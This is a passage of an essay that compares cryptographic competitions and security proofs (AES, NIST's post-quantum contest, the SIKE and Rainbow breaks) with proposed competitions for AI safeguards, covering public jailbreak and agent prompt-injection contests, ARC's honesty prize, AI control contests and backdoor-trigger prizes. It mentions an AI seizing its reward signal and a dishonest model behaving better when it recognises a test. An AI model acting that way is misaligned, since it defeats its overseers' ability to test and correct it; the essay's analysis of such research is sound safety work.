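SIKE entered the competition in 2017 and lasted through three rounds. In July 2022 NIST kept it as one of four candidates for further study. Within about a month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, mathematicians at KU Leuven in Belgium, published an attack that used the extra points and a theorem from 1997 to find the secret map. Their program broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor that was several years old. The largest version took less than a day.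 SIKE's team acknowledged that it was insecure and advised people to stop using it (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025, *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*).

The attack on SIKE came with much less warning than the one on Rainbow. A security margin would not have helped, because it accounts only for known methods, and this one was new. The attack relied on a 25-year-old theorem from a branch of mathematics that few cryptographers knew well. A specialist in that field might have found the attack years earlier.

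### The standards of 2024 and the remaining candidates

In July 2022 NIST also chose its first four winners, and in August 2024 it published standards for three of them. It added a fifth design, HQC, in March 2025.

| Design | Name as a standard | Purpose | Underlying mathematics | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber | ML-KEM | Agreeing on keys | Lattices | Standard since August 2024 |
| Dilithium | ML-DSA | Signatures | Lattices | Standard since August 2024 |
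| SPHINCS+ | SLH-DSA | Signatures | Hash functions | Standard since August 2024 |
| Falcon | FN-DSA | Signatures | Lattices | Still a draft in August 2026 |
| HQC | None yet | Agreeing on keys | Error-correcting codes | NIST's choice in March 2025 |

The information on Falcon's status comes from Encryption Consulting (2026), a firm that sells advice on the new standards. SecurityWeek's *NIST Announces HQC as Fifth Standardized Post Quantum Algorithm* reported that NIST planned to publish a draft HQC standard in early 2026 and the final version in 2027.

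Three of the five designs depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In November 2026, an AI model found a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, though the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. NIST had decided against a backup for AES. For key agreement, however, it had worried even before this attack that a single discovery might leave it without a secure method, so it looked for a second one that used different mathematics.

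The choice of HQC shows how NIST chooses between candidates when neither has been broken. Its closest rival, BIKE, had smaller keys and sent shorter messages. Both methods can fail to decrypt a message, and an attacker who sees enough failures can learn about the secret key. For the smallest version, failures should occur at most once in 2¹²⁸ messages. Researchers found that certain weak keys raised BIKE's average failure rate to at least one in 2¹¹⁷, about 2,000 times too high. BIKE's team changed the decryption method, which appeared to reduce the problem. Alagic and colleagues still considered the analysis of HQC more mature, because HQC's estimated failure rates had stayed stable throughout the competition.

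A third candidate, Classic McEliece, had the longest record. It is based on a scheme from 1978, and decades of work have improved the best attacks only modestly. But its smallest public key is 261,120 bytes, about 116 times the size of HQC's, and few people told NIST they wanted to use it. As with AES, NIST considered more than which design seemed safest.

NIST is also running a separate contest for more signature schemes. *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) lists 14 candidates for the second round. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) names the nine that remained in May 2026: FAEST, HAWK, MAYO, MQOM, QR-UOV, SDitH, SNOVA, SQIsign and UOV. Four of them, MAYO, QR-UOV, SNOVA and UOV, belong to the same family as Rainbow. SQIsign uses isogenies, but it does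 not publish the extra points that made the attack on SIKE possible. So when one design failed, cryptographers worked out which feature had caused the failure and kept studying designs without it, rather than abandoning a whole branch of mathematics.

### What survival shows

Surviving a competition shows that skilled attackers had a design's full description and good reasons to break it, and that the methods they tried failed. The article in Communications of the ACM made this point about AES in 2000 and added that such a result does not inspire confidence. That seems too harsh now that AES has survived another quarter of a century, but it was a fair warning about a result only two or three years old. SIKE later survived for almost five years before it was broken.

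Simple designs have an advantage in a competition because reviewers can examine them more thoroughly in the time available. Nechvatal and colleagues noted that the unusual structures of FROG and HPC made them hard to analyse on NIST's schedule, and they had a similar concern about MARS. A complicated design may go unbroken for two years only because its reviewers have not finished understanding it.

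A competition also tests a design on paper, and the product people use may differ from it. Researchers showed that a smart card running Twofish could leak its entire 128-bit key to someone who measured its power use during 100 encryptions. All 15 original AES candidates were equally vulnerable to this attack. It did not count as a break of the ciphers, because engineers can protect the card, but an unprotected card could still leak its key. Heartbleed was a similar failure, because the fault was in the software and not in the cipher.

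### Breaks before and after adoption

A break during a competition, even after years of review, serves the competition's purpose of finding bad designs. The attacks on Rainbow and SIKE undid years of their designers' work but did little harm to anyone else, because NIST had not recommended either scheme for use. However, if anyone had used SIKE early without a second layer of protection, an attacker who recorded their messages could now decrypt them.

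A break is much harder to deal with after a standard has been adopted, as the end of DES shows. By 1998 a machine could find a DES key in 56 hours, and in 1999 NIST said that it could no longer support ordinary DES for many uses, but it did not withdraw the standard until 2005. Banks and other organisations had built DES into their equipment, and according to Smid, those with a lot of such equipment tended to favour keeping the standard unless someone found a major weakness. People had seen the problem coming for twenty years, because anyone could calculate how soon computers would be fast enough to find a 56-bit key. An attack like the one on SIKE would give a standard's users no time to prepare.

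As of December 2026, nobody has broken a standard that NIST chose through one of these competitions. NIST's one notorious failure, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG in which the NSA probably planted a back door, never went through a competition. But the record is short, since AES has been a standard for 25 years, SHA-3 for 11 and the first post-quantum standards for only two. NIST also came close to standardising Rainbow, a scheme that turned out to be breakable. It made Rainbow a finalist in 2020, meaning it thought the scheme could be ready for standardisation soon after the third round, and the laptop attack appeared only five months before NIST announced the winners.

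## Could a mathematical proof take the place of outside review?

SIKE survived years of public attacks before anyone broke it. A proof that no attack can succeed would be much better evidence than a record of failed attacks. If developers could prove that an AI system was safe, outsiders might only have to check the proof. Since the late 1970s, cryptographers have been trying to prove that their schemes are secure, so there is a long history to learn from.

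### What a security proof shows

A security proof usually shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Michael Rabin gave an early example in 1979. In his encryption scheme, the public key is a large number *n*, which the owner makes by multiplying two secret prime numbers. To encrypt a message, written as a number, the sender squares it, divides by *n* and keeps only the remainder. To decrypt it, the owner finds a square root in this arithmetic, which is easy with the two primes.

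Rabin proved that anyone who can find these square roots can also find the primes. As a toy example, suppose that *n* = 77 and Alice has a machine that finds square roots. She picks the number 10, squares it to get 100, and gives the machine 23, the remainder after dividing by 77. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The machine receives only the remainder, so its answer can't depend on which of the four Alice picked. If it returns 45, she subtracts 10 to get 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. If it returns 32, the same calculation gives 11, the other prime. The answers 10 and 67 don't help her, so each try works half the time, and a few tries are almost certain to succeed.

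In practice, *n* has hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a fast way to factor such a number on an ordinary computer. So nobody knows a fast way to read messages encrypted with Rabin's system either, provided that the attacker has only the public key and the encrypted messages. Cryptographers call such assumptions about what attackers can see and do the model of the attacker.

### Why security proofs fail

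People sometimes market schemes with such proofs as "provably secure". MIRI's 2013 article *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* explains why the phrase is misleading.

Nobody has proved that the underlying problem, factoring large numbers, is hard. Mathematicians have looked for a fast method and not found one, which is the same kind of evidence as a cipher's survival in a competition. A large quantum computer could factor these numbers quickly.

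The model of the attacker may also leave out something that real attackers can do. Soon after Rabin published his scheme, the cryptographer Ron Rivest pointed out that an attacker might trick the owner into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. The owner then plays the part of Alice's machine. The attacker sends 23, gets back 45, and works out the secret primes by the same calculation Rabin used in his proof. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher defeated an early version of RSA encryption by sending altered messages and studying the error messages that came back. Security proofs also usually leave out the physical computer's power consumption and radiation, both of which attackers have used.

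Finally, the proof may be wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme called OMS, with a proof of its security, and described it as more efficient and more secure than similar schemes. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that it was easy to break. The four-page proof contained a mistake that nobody had noticed.

MIRI still wanted proofs because it thought that a very powerful AI might work if its designers proved it correct and would certainly fail if they didn't. The prediction of certain failure seems overconfident, since people rely on plenty of unproven engineering, but "might work if proved correct" fairly describes what proofs have done for cryptography.

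### Wei Dai's doubts

In 2011, Wei Dai worried that somebody would "prove" an AI design safe and then discover that the proof, or its definition of safety, was wrong. He had often seen this happen in cryptography, and had himself published an attack on SSH2, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Cryptographers were still making such mistakes after decades of work on definitions and methods of proof. Dai expected safety proofs for AI to be much harder, and thought nobody would have decades to improve them.

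Another participant objected that proofs about ordinary algorithms seem to fail less often than proofs about encryption. Dai suggested two reasons. People can test algorithms and throw out the bad ones before anyone attempts a proof. It is also easier to define a correct algorithm, such as one that puts a list in order, than a secure encryption scheme, which has to withstand anything a clever opponent might try. Both testing and definition are harder for an AI that must stay good for people, since a failed test might be a catastrophe and "good" is hard to define. The other participant agreed.

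### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) are far more hopeful in *Provably safe systems*. They start from the fact that even a superintelligent AI cannot prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one takes little computation, and one proof checker that can handle nearly all of mathematics is only 300 lines long. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust write a program, require it to prove that the program obeys certain rules, and check the proof with a simple tool.

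Tegmark and Omohundro want to build a requirement for safety proofs into hardware. The chips that run AI would reject any program without a valid safety proof, and machines that make DNA would reject any order without one. Producing a proven program has four parts: discovering a useful algorithm, specifying what the program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. Humans would keep control of the specification, with help from AI. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro considered writing the program and proving it correct to be the hard parts.

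*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) reported that many researchers expected AI to match mathematicians with doctorates at proving theorems within about two years. Progress was rapid, as they expected, and by late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. But a better prover does not help if nobody knows what to ask it to prove.

Dai raised this problem with Omohundro in 2024. He asked whether anyone understood human values well enough to define the properties that a safe society should have, such as secure property rights. Suppose a man lives in an impregnable fortress, and a hostile AI gives him a philosophical argument that is wrong but so convincing that he adopts the AI's goals. Does he still have his property rights? Dai did not see how to define "subverted" in such a case without first answering hard questions about what a person's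 goals are.

Omohundro agreed that such questions matter in the long run but didn't think people had to answer them now. He wanted to start with computers, banks and voting systems, which AI-assisted attackers might soon overwhelm, and to prove that the rules of these systems resist particular classes of attack. Dai replied that this was more feasible but much less ambitious, and would not stop someone from using AI to make a biological weapon. He therefore did not see how it could replace a pause in AI development. Omohundro answered that he had signed a letter calling for a pause, but that any pause would probably be short and people would need to spend it building something. He considered secure hardware and software the necessary first layer. Dai then asked whether any expert in formal methods thought it feasible to define these classes of attack soon, because cryptographers had taken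 decades to define things that seemed much simpler.

Other readers doubted that anyone could prove much about large neural networks. A simple method tracks the range of possible values through a calculation. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, the method gives a range of −1 to 1 for *x* − *x*, although the answer is always 0. Over the billions of operations in a language model, such errors grow until the computed range is useless. Better methods track how the quantities are related, but they can take far too long. Omohundro accepted that trying to bound the behaviour of such networks might not be fruitful. He would leave the network unexplained and require proofs only for the programs and plans it produced. A critic thought that developers who did this for every dangerous use would fall hopelessly behind their competitors.

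One of the proposed projects was a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who likes verification but doubts that it can work so broadly, bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that nobody would have verified such a design and built at least three copies by the end of 2026. Readers immediately asked what counts as picking, and whether it would include using an electronic key that senses pressure and changes its shape. Omohundro said that any security claim has to name a class of attackers. Some months after making the bet, the supporter put his chances of winning below 10 per cent because no relevant project had started. That is better evidence that few people are working on the problem than that it is impossible.

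### What a computer can check

Mathematicians can now write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The author writes definitions, a statement of the theorem and a proof, and Lean accepts the file only if every step follows from earlier ones. This deals with the kind of mistake that ruined OMS. If a person has a one in 10,000 chance of making an error at each step, a proof with 10,000 steps has about a 37 per cent chance of being free of errors. When Lean checks the steps, a long proof is about as reliable as a short one.

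Lean cannot check whether the author stated the right theorem. Suppose a programmer wants to prove a sorting program correct and specifies only that its output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and Lean will not detect that this requirement is missing.

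This has become a practical problem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts, which covered 372 open problems according to DeMillo and Lipton (2026) in *The Industrialization of Noise*. Four days later Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The British mathematician Kevin Buzzard later looked at 290 theorems that came with Lean code and found, in a post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, so this was not deception, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean"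 on the list could easily have believed that it did.

DeMillo and Lipton go further and argue, as they first did with Alan Perlis in 1979, that mathematicians should not believe a theorem until people have read it, criticised it and put it to use. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician who does believe results checked in Lean, concedes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that trusting these checks is basically an appeal to authority. Lean is an unusually good authority, though, because anyone who has the file can run the check again, which is not possible with an auditor's private visit to a company.

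### The Yang–Mills proof

Reviewers looked much more closely at another OpenAI result, a proof that Yang–Mills theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without such a proof. OpenAI produced one, checked in Lean, in October 2026 and gave it to a committee of five outside experts chaired by the physicist David Gross.

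The committee relied on the computer to check the individual steps. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were comparing the definitions and the statement of the problem with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the Lean version agreed with the informal one. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

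The theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Lean would have accepted the weaker theorem even if OpenAI had constructed some other theory, so checking the result required both Lean and the experts. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the proof rests, and Lean does not check attribution.

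The five experts kept the proof to themselves while they worked, and many mathematicians objected. According to a statement quoted by theHigherGeometer on 27 October, everyone should have the same access, and OpenAI had no scientific reason to wait once the Lean version was finished. Lausson (2026) reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the committee put the Lean proof online on 10 November with part of it still missing. Douglas and colleagues thought that the weak theorem justified a short, fixed delay before publication, but that a group should not set such a rule for itself. On 25 November they released everything else they had, marked as unassessed.

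Checking the statement took a few weeks, far less time than a cryptographic competition. But this was a favourable case, because physicists already broadly agreed on what Yang–Mills theory is and the committee could check the formal version against that understanding. Reviewers of a proof that an AI is "safe" would have no standard definition to check it against.

### Which safety properties can people specify?

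People can write precise specifications for many properties of ordinary software. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Properties that depend on human bodies, beliefs or values are much harder to specify precisely.

| Property | What the specification has to define | Can people write it today? |
|---|---|---|
| A program never reads or writes memory that it should not | The programming language and the permitted memory | Yes |
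| Nobody enters a computer without valid credentials | Which credentials are valid and what counts as entry | Yes |
| The core of an operating system behaves as designed | Every operation it offers | Yes, and people have proved it for one called seL4, with enormous effort |
| Nobody can pick a mechanical lock | Every tool an attacker might use, and the physics of the lock | Perhaps, for a limited class of tools |
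| A DNA machine never makes anything dangerous | What each sequence could do in a human body | No |
| An AI never misleads people | What counts as misleading, including true statements out of context | No |
| An AI does not drive humanity extinct | The AI's effects on the whole world | No |

Proofs of even the simpler properties would prevent serious failures. A proof of the first property in the table, for example, would have ruled out Heartbleed. But these proofs also depend on a model of the attacker. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads some rows of a memory chip in a pattern that changes the data in neighbouring rows. Even a correct proof does not cover this attack if it assumes that memory keeps its contents.

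For biology, the difficulty is partly a lack of knowledge. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, which was among the most advanced simulations of its kind. Nobody can simulate what a new virus would do in a human body over several years. Developers could instead prove that a DNA synthesizer will not make any sequence on a list of known dangers. That proof would be useful, but it would not cover dangers missing from the list.

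Larkfield might similarly prove that no answer from Heron reaches a customer without first passing through the misuse filter. It could not prove that the filter blocks every answer that would help someone attack a power grid, because nobody can define that set of answers. Outsiders would still have to attack the filter, read the specification for omissions, and inspect Larkfield's servers to check that the company is running the program that the proof covers.

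## Could AI safety designs be put through a similar competition?

NIST adopted AES without a proof that it was secure, after attackers had failed to break it. Larkfield cannot prove that its filter is secure either, but an outsider can prove it insecure by getting one dangerous answer past it. So a competition might work for some AI safety designs that mathematical proof cannot cover. Its organisers would first have to decide what teams submit, what the entries must achieve and what counts as a break.

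### What teams would submit

A team could enter a safeguard, a training method or a whole system. Safeguards are the easiest to compare, because the organisers could ask every team to build a misuse filter for the same freely available model. Any difference in the results would then come from the filters. As in the AES competition, each team would publish a full description, working code and its own analysis of known attacks. Attackers could then study the filter on their own computers instead of guessing how it works from the answers it lets through.

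Teams should also publish the assumptions behind their designs. *A perspective on AI safety*, which proposes combining cryptography's methods with AI research, recommends stating what a defence assumes about the behaviour of large models and which attackers it should resist. If somebody breaks the defence, others can tell whether the algorithm or the assumption was wrong, much as cryptographers worked out which feature of SIKE had failed.

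Attackers can't test a training method, such as a recipe for making models honest, until someone has trained a model with it. The organisers would have to do the training themselves, because results vary by chance and teams could otherwise submit their luckiest one. They would also need to train models of different sizes, since a method may work on a small model and fail on a large one. Ten methods, each tried three times on models of three sizes, would take 90 training runs.

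A whole system includes the model, its filters, the monitoring software and the staff who respond to alerts, and the public depends on all of these together. But Larkfield would be unlikely to publish everything, and companies' systems differ in so many ways that nobody could tell which part made one system do better than another.

### Writing the requirement

The requirement would specify a harm and how much access, time and money the attackers get. It would also have to limit how much a filter may reduce a model's usefulness, because otherwise a filter that blocks every answer would win. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype filter from Anthropic that resisted two months of attacks but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7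 per cent. A competition could set limits near those figures and disqualify any filter that exceeded them.

Cryptographers judge an attack on a cipher by comparing the work it takes with the work of trying every key. AI safeguards have no such natural baseline, but they could be compared by how much money it takes to get around them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, does this for four leading models. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend on a reliable jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole range of forbidden requests, costing less than an estimated $14,000.

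A competition could call a filter broken if anyone defeats it for less than, say, $100,000. This threshold would be much less stable than one set as a number of keys, because computing gets cheaper and, once somebody publishes an attack, others can copy it for almost nothing. Models also answer the same request differently each time, so the judges would need a rule about repetition, such as counting an attack only if it works in five out of ten fresh attempts.

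### Who would pay and who would judge

Attackers in the AES competition mostly needed skill and an ordinary computer. People who attack a large model also need someone to run it for them, and a popular contest can involve more than a million attempts. AI developers have sponsored most of the recent contests, which is reasonable but means that they fund the attacks on their own models. A government could instead give each team a fixed amount of computing time.

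The judge should not enter its own design, just as NIST did not. Joe O'Brien of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, wrote a brief study in 2022 of large prizes for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that participants need a clear idea of what a winning entry must do. If winning depends on persuading five alignment researchers, outsiders may not enter, or may not accept the result.

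### Public challenges since 2025

Companies and government institutes have already run contests with some of these features.

- Before February 2025, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype of Anthropic's filter, and none found a single jailbreak that worked for all ten forbidden questions.
- In February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the improved version, and four of them got detailed answers to all eight questions.
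- In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, to break their rules. They succeeded more than 62,000 times and defeated all 22 models, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).
- In September 2025, 217 people tried 11 tasks over ten days. As Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) report in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, about 98 per cent of them solved the introductory task and about 34 per cent solved the last.
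- In a three-week contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents through text in emails, files and web pages. They succeeded 8,648 times and defeated all 13 models, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*.

Every model in the two agent contests would have failed the AES standard. The organisers instead ranked the models by how often attacks succeeded. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate means one success in every 200 attempts, and an attacker can send thousands of emails. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts until the end of the contest, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

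The danger in ordinary use is probably lower than these figures suggest. Participants could read the conversation they were trying to hijack, which real attackers can rarely do, and the organisers had turned off step-by-step reasoning in most models. Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit for attacks that get only one chance to influence the agent.

The contests also differed from the AES competition because participants attacked finished products whose designs they could not read. In the two agent contests, they did not know which model they were attacking. A model that withstands such attacks has passed a weaker test than a published cipher that withstands attack. When a model fails, outsiders learn that it has a weakness but often not which part of the design caused it.

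### Disputes over what counts as a break

Anyone could check the attack on MAGENTA by following the calculation. The results of Anthropic's public challenge needed more interpretation. Four people got answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic decided that only one had a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's method borderline, because that person had supplied parts of an answer and had to adapt the method for several questions. An AI model did the grading, and Anthropic later found that 0.26 per cent of the model's decisions would have differed on a second run. That error rate is small, but Anthropic owned the filter, wrote the rules and settled the doubtful cases.

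Before the results came in, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that Anthropic asked only for universal jailbreaks, since a method that works on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap (Willison, 2025). He has a point, because someone planning an attack may need only one answer. Anthropic's standard makes sense for a different danger, a person who needs help with every step of a long project. A competition could settle such a dispute in advance by publishing draft rules for comment, as NIST did.

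Rules cannot settle every dispute. Judges can agree on whether an agent sent money to the wrong account, because a computer can check the record, but they may never agree on whether a model gave somebody subtly slanted advice. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article in an online encyclopaedia, advises researchers to state their proposals as formally as they can, so that critics can show a flaw in a way that compels agreement.

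The article's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a general AI that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that programmers would control the signal and use it to train the AI to do what they wanted. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by taking control of the signal itself. Because the design was fully formal, everyone could see that Hay was right, and nobody could claim he had misread it. But AIXI is an idealisation that no computer can run, and nobody has a comparable specification of what a large language model will do.

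### Targets that change

The AES cipher has not changed since 2001, so each failed attack adds to the evidence that it is secure. Frontier models are usually replaced too soon to build up such evidence. OpenAI began taking applications for a contest to test GPT-5.5's biology safeguards on 23 April 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). By July, it had announced that it was turning the contest into a permanent programme and that only GPT-5.6 would remain in it after testing ended on the 27th (OpenAI, 2026).

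Safeguards change quickly as well. In January 2026, less than a year after the public challenge, *Constitutional Classifiers++* described a new Anthropic filter. Anthropic's researchers had found two kinds of attack that got past the old filter, and the replacement was harder to defeat and needed much less compute. The earlier participants' 3,700 hours of work helped Anthropic improve its filters, but they are not evidence that the new one is secure.

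Anthropic made no repairs to its filter during the challenge, just as NIST had allowed none to CRYPTON. For AI, such a rule makes the test less realistic, because a developer who notices a successful attack can update a filter within days, far faster than banks could replace DES. A competition might do better to judge methods for building filters, since the methods last longer than any one filter. It could also repeat the attacks at intervals. Dziemian and colleagues plan to run their contest every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models, because fixed tests soon go out of date.

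### Attacks that could do harm

A published attack on a candidate cipher does little harm, but a successful attack on a biology safeguard may produce real instructions for a weapon. Other people can also use the attack on the same model until the developer fixes the flaw. OpenAI therefore admits only people it has vetted and requires them to keep their prompts, the model's answers and their findings secret, so outsiders cannot learn from the results or check them.

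The agent contests avoided much of this danger by using simulated emails, shops and medical records. Even so, Dziemian and colleagues shared most of the successful attacks only with developers and the British and American government institutes. They published 95 attacks that had worked against the open-weight model Qwen but not against any of the closed models.

The organisers of a filter competition could use harmless secrets. They might teach a model facts about an invented chemical and ask each team to stop anyone from extracting them. Everyone could then publish every attack. But a filter may protect a few invented facts well and still fail on real chemistry, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary schoolwork.

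Some participants would also find flaws in models already in use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. A competition would have to provide one.

### The 2022 prize for honest answers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran a contest in early 2022 that came closer to testing training methods. ARC asked for ways to elicit latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to report honestly what it knows.

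ARC's standard example is an AI that watches a diamond through a camera and predicts what the camera will show next. A thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. The AI may have information about the theft that a person watching the video lacks. Developers could train a second program, the reporter, to answer questions using the AI's internal workings, but they can train it only on questions whose answers people can check. A reporter that gives the true answer will do well in training, but so will one that gives the answer a person watching the video would believe, because the two answers differ only when people are fooled.

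Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a proposal could win $5,000 if it dealt with every counterexample ARC had listed. Especially promising ideas could win up to $50,000. ARC could add counterexamples during the contest, and later proposals had to deal with those too.

One group of proposals relied on the idea that a small change in the world should usually change an honest answer only slightly. Suppose the thief puts up the screen a little faster on each attempt, until the camera no longer catches the movement. The diamond is gone every time, but a reporter that copies human beliefs will suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". These proposals would penalise such jumps. ARC answered that an AI might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding the word "not" would then be a tiny change inside the AI but a huge one in the world,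 so an honest reporter's answers would jump as well.

Another proposal was to start with a weak AI, train an honest reporter for it, and adjust the reporter slightly each time the AI improved. ARC notes that many machine-learning researchers hope for something like this. ARC's counterexample was an AI that begins to understand the world in a new way. Copying human beliefs might then be easier for the reporter than learning to translate the new kind of knowledge.

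Any competition that tests small models to learn about large ones faces a serious difficulty. When cryptographers attack seven rounds of Rijndael, they can count the rounds that remain, but AI researchers do not know how to measure how far a model on which a method worked is from one on which it will fail.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged 30 proposals in the first round and awarded $70,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. It would have awarded another $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to *ELK prize results*. ARC had found a counterexample to every main family of proposals, and most of the ideas resembled ones it had already considered.

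Like cryptographers, ARC rejected methods because of failures that might never happen in practice. But its counterexamples described imaginary AIs, and ARC had to decide how far-fetched each one was. It admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It was both the judge and the main attacker. Participants could win money for new counterexamples, but they had less reason than the AES teams to attack one another's proposals, because several proposals could win.

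### "Show me what you've broken"

Arbital's *Show me what you've broken* takes its title from Bruce Schneier, who wanted people to prove their competence by breaking other people's systems before vouching for their own. The page gives the same advice to anyone who wants to demonstrate skill in AI alignment. A short exchange on the page is about how much AI researchers should copy cryptographers.

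One commenter objected that modern cryptography does not work this way, except perhaps in the design of ciphers, and that the approach is at best debatable for value alignment, the problem of giving an AI good values. Breaking things matters for ciphers because "we couldn't break it" is generally the best result anyone can hope for. The commenter thought people can say much more about a design in the rest of cryptography and in value alignment. The reply was that breaking a widely used system brings great prestige throughout computer security, and that security and cryptography begin with understanding how to break systems.

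The two were partly discussing different things. The reply is about how people learn and prove their skill, and it seems right about that. The objection is about the evidence for a design, and it is right about much of cryptography. Rabin's proof, for example, is more informative than a list of failed attacks. For value alignment, such evidence is only a hope, since nobody has a comparable result for a large trained model. Survival under attack may be the best evidence available there too, but it is weaker evidence than it is for a cipher. A cipher treats an attacker's data like any other data, whereas a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, so a dishonest model could win a competition for honesty.

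### Nuclear hotlines

Tom Berson, a cryptologist and former president of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, asked in *The AES Project* (2020) whether the AES model could help countries jointly develop parts of their nuclear command systems, most likely a crisis hotline. He attributed the success of AES to a clear vision of the result, explicit requirements, trust among the participants, and an existing community. Almost every designer of an AES candidate belonged to the association and regularly went to its conferences.

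Berson doubted that a hotline project could count on these conditions. Governments may regard a hotline as a legitimate target for spying, so they would be tempted to sabotage the process. He was cautiously optimistic that the cryptographers could form a community, but they would have to work with soldiers and officials from rival nations. He also thought that a hotline probably needs no new cryptography. A competition would then select the best existing cryptography without solving the problem of trust.

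AI safety meets some of Berson's conditions, including a community of attackers, though that community may be fragile. The company Gray Swan has run public contests since 2024, and about 15,000 people joined its online community. The best performer on its original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. But its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*) that attacking AI agents now takes much more technical skill and that fewer people are able and willing to do it. The company offered $300,000 in prizes that October, along with training for beginners.

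A shared vision is harder to find in AI safety than in encryption. NIST wanted one cipher that everybody could use, and entrants could expect the whole world to adopt the winning design. AI companies each build their own safeguards, and no organisation can promise that they will use a competition's winner. A government could, however, promise to require the winning method in the AI systems it buys, which would give companies a reason to enter.

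### Contests that could start now

Competitions suit problems where the judges can find out the right answer. These include testing filters that guard a harmless secret and defences that stop outsiders from hijacking an agent, because the organisers can check whether the secret came out or the agent took the forbidden action. Teams could publish these designs in full, and rivals could attack them for a year or more while the model stays the same.

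In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney suggests a similar contest for AI control, which means limiting the damage that an untrustworthy AI can do. Teams would use a weak model to supervise a stronger one that the organisers had deliberately made misaligned. They would have to catch its malicious actions with a set level of reliability, using limited computing power. The contest would show whether the supervision works on that model, but it would be weaker evidence about models misaligned in ways the organisers had not thought of.

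Methods for examining a model's internal workings also suit a contest if the organisers hide something for people to find. Delaney's example is a $50,000 prize that the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered for finding the secret trigger in a model they had altered. The organisers knew the trigger, so they could recognise a correct answer at once.

Nobody knows whether a given training method would give a powerful AI good values. ARC's contest was useful for collecting ideas and finding their flaws, but it could not have certified a winner. Delaney imagines a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, which organisers would pay only if a diverse panel of researchers agreed with high confidence that somebody had done it. Unlike the losing AES teams, who could check NIST's reasoning, the losing entrants would have little to check except the panel's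 opinion.

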